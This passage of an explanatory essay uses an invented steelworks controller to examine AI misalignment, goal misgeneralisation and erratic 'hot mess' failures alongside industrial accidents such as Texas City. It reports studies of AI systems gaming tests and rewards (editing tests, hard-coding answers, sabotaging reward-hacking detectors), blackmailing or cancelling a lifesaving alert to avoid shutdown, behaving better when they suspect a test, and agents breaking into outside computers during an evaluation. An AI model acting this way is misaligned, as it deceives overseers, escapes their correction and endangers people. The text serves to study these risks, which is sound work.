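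This calculation assumes that the mistakes fall on lethal plans at random. A model that reliably connected slow fans with carbon monoxide might reject all 20,000. So whether language models can safely supervise a strong optimiser depends on which plans they misjudge as well as how often they make mistakes.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Researchers call a misspecified objective outer misalignment. Inner misalignment occurs when training on an acceptable objective produces a system with a different goal, such as the controller that learned to open the doors instead of keeping the air clean. On most days, an observer could not tell that controller from one that had learned the intended goal.

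The original steelworks controller, rewarded for tonnage alone, is a case of outer misalignment. Suppose the engineers use reinforcement learning to train a second controller with a better reward, which subtracts a large amount whenever anybody breathes bad air. In every training run, the hall lights are on when people are inside and off when the hall is empty. The second controller learns to keep the air clean only when the lights are on. One night after installation, the power to the lights fails and a maintenance crew goes in with torches. The controller doesn't keep the air clean for them because the lights are off.

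| Furnace hall | What the engineers want | Controller rewarded for tonnage alone | Controller that learned to go by the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew inside, lights on | Fans running | Fans slowed | Fans running |
| Empty, lights off | Fans slowed | Fans slowed | Fans slowed |
| Crew inside, lights off | Fans running | Fans slowed | Fans slowed |

The situation in the last row never occurred in training. In the other two rows, the second controller does exactly what the engineers want, so it gets as much reward as a controller that had learned to protect people. Another million training runs of the same kind would not reveal the difference between that controller and the second one, but a few runs with people in a dark hall could. The engineers would fix the first controller by changing the reward and the second by changing the training conditions.

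The second case is goal misgeneralisation if the controller is still competently pursuing a goal in the dark hall. If it had set the fans erratically there, that would be an ordinary failure of skill. It can be hard to tell a goal from a habit, but the engineers could find out more by letting the controller operate the lights in a simulator. It would have a reason to turn them off if its goal is to make as much steel as possible while keeping the air clean in a lit hall, but not if it has only learned to match the fans to the lights.

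Only a learned controller can fail in this second way. Model predictive control calculates its plans directly from the written objective, so its model of the plant can be wrong, but it can't acquire a different goal.

Nobody can yet reliably predict which of several goals training will produce. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses this with the example of a child punished for trying to steal a cookie. Scott Alexander, a blogger, suggests that the child's brain might consider two rules, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught, so the second rule keeps failing, and he settles on the first and may never revise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies, with what he calls a "facile answer", that the Soviets believed people could be shaped this way regardless of their innate instincts, and failed when they tried.

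A steelworks controller might similarly learn to keep the air clean either everywhere or only around the gas sensor. If it tries the second rule while it is still bad at predicting inspections, it loses reward and may drop the rule permanently, but the rule earns reward if the controller first tries it after learning to predict inspections well. Alexander's hopeful story therefore depends on the system trying to cheat before it can cheat well.

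### What the paperclips were meant to show

In October 2022, Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people misunderstood the paperclip example. *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a question posted on LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the lesson people usually draw from it "is false and not valuable". One person answered that in Yudkowsky's version the builders were aiming at something useful, but the AI ended up pursuing paperclips. The same person wrote that tiny molecular squiggles would make the point better because they are a more realistic result of an imperfectly learned goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky's example is about inner misalignment.

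His 2003 message is too brief to confirm this account. In a paper from the same year, Bostrom blames the programmers' design, which makes the failure a case of outer misalignment, so readers who learned the example from Bostrom did not misunderstand it.

Yudkowsky rejects stories like the steelworks one as first told, in which the controller is rewarded for tonnage alone. MIRI's researchers think this kind of story makes the problem look too easy. Soares has said that most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and much less is in choosing the goal. If he is right, an owner who could get a superintelligence to pursue tonnage reliably would already have solved most of the problem. This is a good reason to doubt the steelworks story at world scale. It is a weak reason at plant scale, because engineers can write tonnage into a conventional optimiser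 in one line of code, and the optimiser will maximise it.

### Where a present-day agent's objective comes from

An agent built on a language model has no line of code that sets its goal. Its goal depends on the rewards its developer used in training, the written principles the developer trained it to follow, and its operator's prompt. Suppose the steelworks puts such an agent in charge of scheduling its furnaces.

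Developers often reward a model in training for passing automatic tests, for instance of computer code, and a model that fools the tests earns the same reward as one that does the job. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models were cheating on its tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 submitted one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing. When METR asked about such strategies, the model disavowed them and showed that it knew users did not want them.

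That is strong evidence against Pinker's second premise, because the model caused the trouble without misunderstanding anything. It doesn't refute Barnett, who was describing how models treat ordinary requests, most of which have no score attached. But a furnace scheduler would have a score, because its tonnage would be measured every day.

Rewards also don't fully determine what a model learns. Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. When they repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was equally faulty both times, so the difference came from what the model learned about the behaviour being rewarded.

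Written principles can cover things that the steelworks' owners never mention. A model trained to avoid harming people should protect the crew without being asked. But training may teach it to state a principle more reliably than to act on it, and a principle about harm may conflict with one about following the operator's instructions. The agent also needs information about what the plant's equipment does. If the control system lists the fans only as "auxiliary load 7", an agent with good principles could still switch them off, because nothing in the system shows that people depend on them.

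Pinker's objection is strongest when applied to the operator's prompt. A good model told to maximise throughput will normally fill in much of what the owners left out. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an older attempt at this, a command on Symbolics computers called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When a command produced an error, the user could type DWIM and the machine would guess the intended command, often correctly. Slowing the fans produces no error message, so the agent would have to detect by itself that something was wrong.

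An agent that understands what its owners want can also fail to convey it to the other software it uses. The agent might ask a conventional optimiser to cut two megawatts of auxiliary load, expecting it to cut the lights and heating. If the fans are the cheapest load to cut, the optimiser will slow them instead.

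## What has been observed in industry and in AI systems

No public report seems to attribute a death or a major industrial accident to an AI controller that pursued a badly specified objective. The evidence is indirect and comes from an industrial disaster in which people relied on the wrong measure of safety, and from AI systems that exploited flaws in how they were scored, mostly in tests where nobody could get hurt.

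### The search for a real case

A news search in late 2026 found only industrial accidents with causes other than a badly specified AI goal. This narrow search turned up recent press reports, mostly about investigations by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), and did not systematically cover AI incident databases or the files of regulators in other countries. It would also miss a case that investigators attributed to operator error without asking what the control software was maximising.

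The accident closest in setting to the steelworks happened in August 2025 at Clairton Coke Works, a U.S. Steel plant near Pittsburgh, where an explosion killed two workers and injured 11. La Nación's *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* does not mention AI. It describes workers flushing a gas valve with pressurised water, for which the company had no written procedure. The valve, which was made of brittle cast iron and was more than 70 years old, ruptured and released coke oven gas.

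A furnace explosion two months earlier at a Shell plastics plant, also in Pennsylvania, killed nobody but is more relevant to the fifth assumption. It shows that a plant's owners may know about a hazard and still have no independent protection against it. According to Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion*, somebody opened two valves at once by mistake, working from a screen that showed three valves with nearly identical labels. Shell's own hazard analyses had identified the resulting backflow of gas as potentially fatal. But the plant had not set up the available automatic controls to prevent it while the furnace was isolated, and relied instead on 11 safeguards that required people to follow procedures. An AI controller with authority over those valves could have made the same mistake, and no automatic control would have stopped it.

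Automatic control has contributed to deaths before, as with Boeing's MCAS flight software, but MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not maximising anything.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers run hazardous equipment directly. If such controllers caused on average one fatal accident per 200 years of operation, 100 of them running for three years each would still have a 22% chance of causing none.

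### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known report of a real case is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's summary of the talk, which Willison (2023) quotes, described a simulated drone whose job was to destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The summary said the drone attacked the operator for refusing permission, because training had rewarded it for destroying sites. When the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, according to the summary, the drone destroyed the communication tower instead.

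After the story spread, the Society added a note to its summary saying that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) has the fullest copy of the note, which adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". News outlets had to correct their stories, and PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*.

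The story is therefore not evidence for any of the six assumptions. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, but it would require an odd design in which the drone earned points for strikes the operator had not approved. If only approved strikes counted, the drone would earn nothing more after killing the operator.

### Texas City and the injury rate

Human organisations also pursue proxies, and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 is a well-documented example. It involved no AI.

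On 23 March 2005 workers were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet tall. According to the CSB, they pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about eight feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. When the tower overflowed, three relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and injured another 180.

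BP had judged safety at the refinery largely by its personal injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. Most of the accidents counted in such a rate are falls and other mishaps that hurt one person at a time. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases process safety, and it can get worse at a refinery even while the injury rate improves.

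The injury rate also affected pay. In the refinery's bonus plan, cost targets counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and for 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. The standard US version of the rate leaves out deaths. BP's own calculation included them but counted a death the same as an injury. In the formula $U = T - cD$, this is like setting $c$ to the weight of a minor injury.

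A rate of this kind does not reflect the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 recordable injuries a year, plus a 2% chance each year of an explosion as bad as the one at Texas City. Averaged over many years, the explosion would add about four casualties a year. But the refinery has a 90% chance of going five years without an explosion, and its injury rate over those years would be the same as if there were no risk of one.

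After the accident, BP followed a CSB recommendation and set up an independent panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety at its five US refineries, which gave the company a false sense of confidence. BP also had figures relevant to process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they showed about the risk of a major accident. The panel noted that other companies also relied on injury rates.

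The number of leaks and spills at BP's Texas City refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks that the refinery completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager in charge said this share had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. This suggests that people paid attention to whatever the bonus counted, although budget cuts or staff shortages could also explain the decline.

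On 15 March 2005 the safety business plan for BP's Texas City refinery warned that the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". The explosion happened six days later. BP executives had considered intervening further, but one told the CSB that they decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

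That decision is the clearest link between the faulty measure and the disaster, but there were many other causes. The CSB also blames broken instruments, inadequate training, years of cost-cutting, and the probable exhaustion of operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more consecutive days. The Baker panel did not investigate the causes of the explosion. Better indicators would have helped only if BP had then paid for repairs.

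Texas City strongly supports the first assumption of the AI controller scenario. A large company with plenty of engineers measured safety in a way that left out the hazard most likely to kill many people at once. It also supports the fourth, because the problem persisted through years of audits and near misses. In the five years before the explosion, liquid in the tower rose above the level gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and the operators did not report this. As for the fifth, the gauge and the alarm failed on the same day without anyone trying to defeat them, and the relief valves sent the liquid somewhere dangerous.

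The comparison is much weaker for the second assumption. Nobody at BP searched for the combination of spending cuts and working practices that would give the highest profit with the lowest injury rate. Thousands of people made separate decisions, and many cared about things the measure didn't cover. The safety manager warned by email in February 2005 that something bigger was about to happen. The refinery's head argued against a 25% budget cut and recovered a little less than half the money. A controller that maximised tonnage would have no reason to do either. But engineers who found the fault in a controller's objective could correct it in an afternoon, while BP had known about problems at Texas City since at least 2002.

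The industry has since added measures of the hazards that the injury rate leaves out. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a standard published in 2010 that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for public reporting, and individual plants use the others internally. An engineer could build similar indicators, such as the number of leaks, into a controller's objective, but they would still be proxies for safety. At Texas City, staff ticked off safety steps that they had not carried out, so a high completion rate could also have been misleading.

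### Reward hacking, from a boat race to coding agents

AI experiments provide evidence about search, which Texas City does not. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard early example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for finishing, so the agent stayed in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

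The boat example supports the first two assumptions, because the score left out what the designers wanted and trial and error found a way to exploit the gap. It leaves the fourth in doubt, because anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the problem. Pan and colleagues' traffic and insulin simulations are closer to a plant, because bad behaviour in them can look like good control. Simulations like these cannot show whether a real plant would give a controller the means to do harm, or whether the plant's protective layers would fail.

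Language models now do something similar when they work as agents, taking many steps on their own to complete a task. METR's June 2025 report on cheating, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, gives rates for OpenAI's o3:

| Set of tasks | Runs | Runs with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 128 | 39 | 30% |
| HCAST (a wider range of software tasks) | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |

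On one RE-Bench task, the model cheated in every run. METR thought the large difference between the two sets of tasks might be because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. If so, steelworks owners should be careful about letting an agent read the software that counts the plant's tonnage, and even more careful about letting it edit that software.

It can be hard to decide what counts as cheating, since a clever shortcut is sometimes a good solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by altering the automatic tests for ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written description of what the program should do. For example, a test might accept only 6 where the description clearly implies 5. No honest solution can pass, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of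 these tasks, which was based on real software projects. The models cheated, for instance, by editing the tests or by writing programs that recognised particular test inputs and returned the expected answers.

Letting GPT-5 stop and flag the problem for a human reduced its cheating from 54% to 9% on a second version of the same tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

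During the power shortage, the invented steelworks can produce only about 43 units if the gas has to stay at 20 ppm, so an agent that must also meet the fixed target of 60 has the same kind of impossible task. An agent in that position needs an accepted way to report that it cannot meet the target.

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave elsewhere. This concerns the version of the first assumption in which training instils the wrong goal. The researchers first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks could work. When they later asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. The researchers had taught it the tricks in advance, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training would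 have this effect.

All these results support the first assumption, and they support the second more strongly than Texas City does. They do not prove that a language model compares plans and picks the one with the highest expected score. It may be repeating habits that earned rewards in training, which would make it less likely to discover a harmful action that nobody had rewarded. The evidence for the fourth assumption is mixed. Developers released models that still cheated, but outside researchers caught the cheating by reading the records of the models' runs. The third and fifth assumptions are untested, since the worst that could happen was a bad program with a good score. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cheat more or less often.

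### The executive in the server room

Another experiment gave language models the chance to let someone die. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email agent at an invented company, with a harmless business goal. The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against the company, such as a plan to replace the model or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

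In the best-known version, the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

The lethal version superficially resembles the steelworks. The executive is trapped in a server room where the oxygen level and temperature are deadly. An automatic system raises an emergency alert, which the model has the authority to cancel. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some trials, although the models had been told that cancelling was only for false alarms.

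The executive's death helped the model achieve its goals, because he was planning to replace it with a model that had different ones. In the steelworks scenario, the crew's deaths are a side effect. The controller gains nothing from them and would leave the fans on if they used no power. The experiment is better evidence about resistance to being stopped than about neglect. A closer test would put a stranger in the server room and have the rescue reduce the company's output.

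The study supports part of the fifth assumption, since a model with authority over an alarm may silence it during a real emergency. But the researchers gave the model that authority and the means to cause harm, so the study cannot show how often real plants would do the same. It also supports the second assumption to some extent, because many of the models wrote out reasoning that connected the harmful action to their goal. It is not relevant to the sixth assumption.

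Lynch and colleagues describe the lethal scenario as extremely contrived, more so than the blackmail scenario, and say they know of no such behaviour in real use. The emails give the model all the relevant facts and leave it few other ways to protect its goal. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This difference is worrying if it means that the model behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking. But the model reached these conclusions itself, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

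A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This supports the first two assumptions outside a simulation. It also slightly supports the sixth, because the agents gained access to computers that were not part of the evaluation. They controlled no industrial equipment, so the incident doesn't show whether a plant controller would have the physical means to kill anyone, or whether the plant's protective layers would stop it.

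## Accidents caused by erratic behaviour

An AI could also cause an industrial accident without steadily pursuing any goal. Hägele and colleagues call such a system a "hot mess" and suggest that future AI failures may look more like this than like consistent pursuit of an unintended goal. In their illustration, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

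This account does not require the first two assumptions of the steelworks scenario, the flawed objective and the search for ways to maximise it. It still requires the other three plant-scale assumptions, because an erratic controller can kill people only if it has the physical means, testing misses the problem and the protective layers fail. A steelworks is dangerous enough that a few senseless settings could kill the crew, although Marklund and colleagues argue that catastrophe usually requires competence.

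An erratic system would be much less likely to take over the world, but it could still cause an accident, which may need only one bad step. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 steps and the system has a 1% chance of permanently straying from the plan at each one. It would complete the takeover about once in 23,000 attempts.

### How to measure incoherence

Hägele and colleagues had AI models attempt the same task many times and compared the results with the correct one. In the simplest version of their method, $x$ is the result, $t$ is the target, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

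$$\mathbb{E}[(x-t)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[x]-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The squared bias, $(\mathbb{E}[x]-t)^2$, measures how far the average result is from the target. The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, measures how much the results scatter around their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the system makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

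Consider three invented controllers that try to hold a vessel at a target pressure. The vessel bursts at 8 units over the target.

| Pressure | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence | Runs that burst the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 over | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | All |
| 10 over or 10 under, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 | Half |
| On target or 20 over, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | Half |

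Any of these controllers could burst the vessel, so the score is a poor measure of danger. A stronger vessel that burst at 15 over would survive both the controller that scores 0 and the one that scores 1, but not the one that scores 0.5. A controller that strayed by only 0.01 in either direction would also score 1 but would be harmless.

### What the tests found

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and repairs to real software. The researchers also asked the models how they would behave as AIs, for instance if somebody wanted to disconnect them. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and for software they recorded which automatic tests the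 model's code passed.

The clearest finding is that errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the models may simply have been guessing when a question was too hard for them. To test this, Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median attempts at the same task with shorter ones. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer attempts, although these succeeded about as often.

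Even this comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because a model may take longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself caused the errors.

The results on model size are mixed. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, although the second trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. They also report a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent, but the survey measured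 the impressions of 11 people, not how an AI would run a plant.

Another experiment tested whether models become good optimisers before or after they learn the right goal. Hägele and colleagues wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. They then trained neural networks of various sizes to predict the program's next step from any position. In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as models learning the correct objective sooner than the ability to pursue it over a long sequence.

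But all the training paths headed for the correct point, so the experiment can't show what happens when designers supply a wrong goal. The small networks' bias is also a poor model of misalignment, because a network that stalls halfway down the bowl lacks skill, and nothing suggests that it has a different goal.

### Objections to the hot-mess account

Critics object first to the word "incoherence". People normally use it for someone who contradicts himself or can't stick to a plan, but the measure covers only how errors vary between attempts. A controller that hits its target in 998 of 1,000 attempts, overshoots by 10 once and undershoots by 10 once gets the maximum score of 1, although it sticks to its task almost perfectly. Hägele and colleagues say in their revised summary that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they happen.

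A system can also vary its behaviour in pursuit of a single goal. Suppose a supervisor inspects the steelworks hall on random nights, and the controller takes this into account. It might slow the fans on random nights too, as a poker player bluffs at random to stay unpredictable. The gas should be at 20 ppm. If it is at 20 ppm on half the nights and 990 ppm on the rest, the controller scores 0.5, even though its goal every night is to produce more steel.

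Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, one that moves from state to state as it produces text or takes actions, and systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of all such systems. Critics reply that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet developers have built them, because training doesn't pick systems at random. Developers also want agents that can complete long tasks, so they have a strong commercial reason to make them stick to a goal.

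The tests reveal little about open-ended goals, because the measure needs a correct answer to compare results with. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that the measure therefore misses a third kind of failure, in which a system gives consistent answers that gradually stop matching reality while it still passes its checks. Kinne founded a company to detect this kind of drift, so she has an interest in the argument, but the problem is familiar in plants. Suppose a gas sensor's reading falls a further 1 ppm below the true level each week. After 30 weeks, a controller that holds the reading at 20 ppm is holding the air at 50 ppm. An engineer who compared the controller only with its own sensor would find no error, but one with an accurate meter would record the difference as bias. The formula can therefore detect drift if somebody keeps the target up to date.

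The measure also merges failures that have different causes. Suppose a language-model agent schedules the furnaces, and in the morning it reads a note that a maintenance crew will be in the hall all day. By the afternoon, thousands of steps later, it may slow the fans because the note no longer affects its decisions. If there was no note, it may slow the fans without asking whether anyone is inside. Or it may know about the crew, take full account of them, and slow the fans anyway. All three failures can vary from run to run, but only the last suggests that something is wrong with the agent's goal.

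### Why better training can leave the wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues say their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their own tasks, but they worry that where it exists, it would come to dominate the error as models improve.

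For example, suppose the gas in the steelworks should stay at 20 ppm, but the engineers mistakenly train the fan controller on a target of 30 ppm.

| Stage of training | Average gas (ppm) | Standard deviation | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 34 | 10 | 196 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Late | 30 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

Further training removes almost all the erratic behaviour, and almost all the remaining error comes from the engineers' mistake. The original steelworks controller, rewarded only for tonnage, has a much larger error of the same kind.

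The study also covers only some of the systems that could run a plant. All the commercial systems it tested were language models, which rarely control industrial equipment directly. Model predictive control normally produces the same plan from the same measurements, so if its objective omits the air supply, it will consistently ignore the air supply when planning.

### Older explanations of accidents

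Long before language models existed, researchers explained industrial accidents without attributing them to a wrong goal. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways the operators don't understand, and tightly coupled, so that one event quickly leads to another. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion.

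Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply this theory to AI in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They argue that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder to understand, and so makes such accidents more common. They also discuss the reply that "inevitable" may not mean much in practice. A plant that averages one accident in a million years will certainly have one if it runs forever, but probably won't in 40 years. Some organisations avoid major accidents for long periods through constant training, redundancy and a culture of vigilance. But a good record can make people complacent, and their habits can slowly depart from the written procedures, as they did at Texas City.

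Williams and Yampolskiy also describe a fault that engineers found in adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller continually estimates how the plant responds to it. If the plant runs very steadily for a long time, the estimates drift because the measurements contain too little information to keep them accurate. Eventually the controller starts swinging the plant back and forth. The swings supply the missing information, so the estimates recover and the plant settles. Engineers call this bursting. Bursting comes closest to the hot-mess account, because the controller has the right target throughout and behaves perfectly for long periods before and after the fault.

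Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposes in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that explanations of accidents should go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational causes. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* is a set of slides with a similar approach. It attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as a wrong assumption about how the equipment operates, which means that software can meet its requirements exactly and still be unsafe.

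Suppose the steelworks has a rule that freezes every setting when any sensor reports a fault. A minor fault occurs just after the furnaces have gone to full power but before the fans have sped up. The rule holds the furnaces at full power and the fans at low speed, and gas fills the hall. As in the original scenario, the software has done what the engineers asked for, but here it hasn't searched for anything.

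Boeing's MCAS flight software is a real case of this type. It pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Arnold and Toner point out that the plane used no machine learning, and attribute the crashes to Boeing's haste to compete with Airbus.

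Their fictional chemical plant, where a windstorm disrupts the sensors and the vents stay open, has a similar weakness. The company installs its vent controller after a series of operator errors. Engineers have trained the model on millions of hours of operating data, and it easily handles changes to the plant that used to confuse people, so the staff come to trust it. They might have noticed the damaged sensors if they had trusted the model less. Managers elsewhere in the plant had also started a production run to meet an urgent order, and without that run there would have been no chlorine to escape.

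Neither MCAS nor the vent controller is an example of a wrong goal or of erratic behaviour. Given the same false reading, each would presumably make the same mistake every time, so its error would count as bias even though it was not competently pursuing a harmful objective. A low incoherence score is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal.

The behaviour of language-model agents can also fall between the two accounts. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often behaved unsafely after ordinary errors, such as missing files, while still trying to finish their tasks.

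### How investigators could find the cause

After a fatal accident at the steelworks, investigators would find slow fans and a hall full of gas whatever the cause. If the plant had recorded the controller's inputs and settings, the investigators could recreate the conditions in a simulator and change one thing at a time. Suppose they have three possible explanations: the controller maximises tonnage, it behaves erratically, or it sets the fans by a gas sensor that is stuck at zero.

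| Test | Maximises tonnage | Behaves erratically | Relies on the stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same conditions | Slows the fans every time | Slows them in some runs | Slows them every time |
| Supply spare power | Leaves the fans on | Slows them in some runs | Slows them every time |
| Correct the gas reading | Slows the fans every time | Slows them in some runs | Leaves the fans on |

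Repeating the conditions can't distinguish a wrong objective from a stuck sensor. The test with spare power is more informative, since it removes the controller's reason to slow the fans. The investigators could also lock the fans at full speed in the simulator. A controller that maximises tonnage would then take the power from elsewhere, perhaps from the pumps that cool the furnace walls, while one that follows a fixed rule about fans would not.

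The plant's earlier records could also help investigators. If the controller made 20 unexplained changes to the fans and every one increased steel output, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower output, all 20 would raise it only about once in a million times. But the investigators would need a record of every unexplained change, including those that made the air cleaner, which people are unlikely to have reported.

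Language-model agents are harder to investigate. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) warns that the cause of a failure can be spread across many steps, with the agent's surroundings changing at each one. Examining the model's internals at the moment of the accident may therefore reveal little.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead labels every step of a run as correct or incorrect, and measures how much more likely an error is after another error than after a correct step. If an agent makes an error 30% of the time after an error and 5% after a correct step, the ratio is 6. A high ratio shows that errors persist, but either a wrong goal or an early misunderstanding could cause that. Some runs fail with no single decisive mistake. For the agent that lost track of the maintenance crew, repeating the note just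 before it sets the fans would be a more useful test. If it then leaves them on, the cause was lost information and not a wrong goal.

The owners need to know the cause because the remedies differ. Averaging several attempts can reduce erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues found that the variance of o4-mini's answers to science questions fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts they averaged. If the controller that is 10 over or 10 under made four independent proposals and used their average, its variance would fall from 100 to 25. Averaging would not help the controller that is always 10 over. Correcting a faulty target could fix that constant error but would not reduce the first controller's scatter.

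Averaging also has limits in a real plant. The engineers could average several proposed settings before applying one, but they can't run a whole shift several times and average the results, because the first run could fill the hall with toxic gas.

An automatic trip can protect the crew from both an erratic controller and one that maximises output, but bypassing the trip is riskier with the second kind if it can detect the bypass. If the trip is bypassed 5% of the time and each controller causes 100 dangerous upsets a year, about five of the erratic controller's upsets would happen during a bypass, whereas the output-maximising controller might cause all 100 of its upsets then. Owners who can't rule out a wrong objective would have to hide the bypass from the controller or stop the furnaces until the trip is working again.
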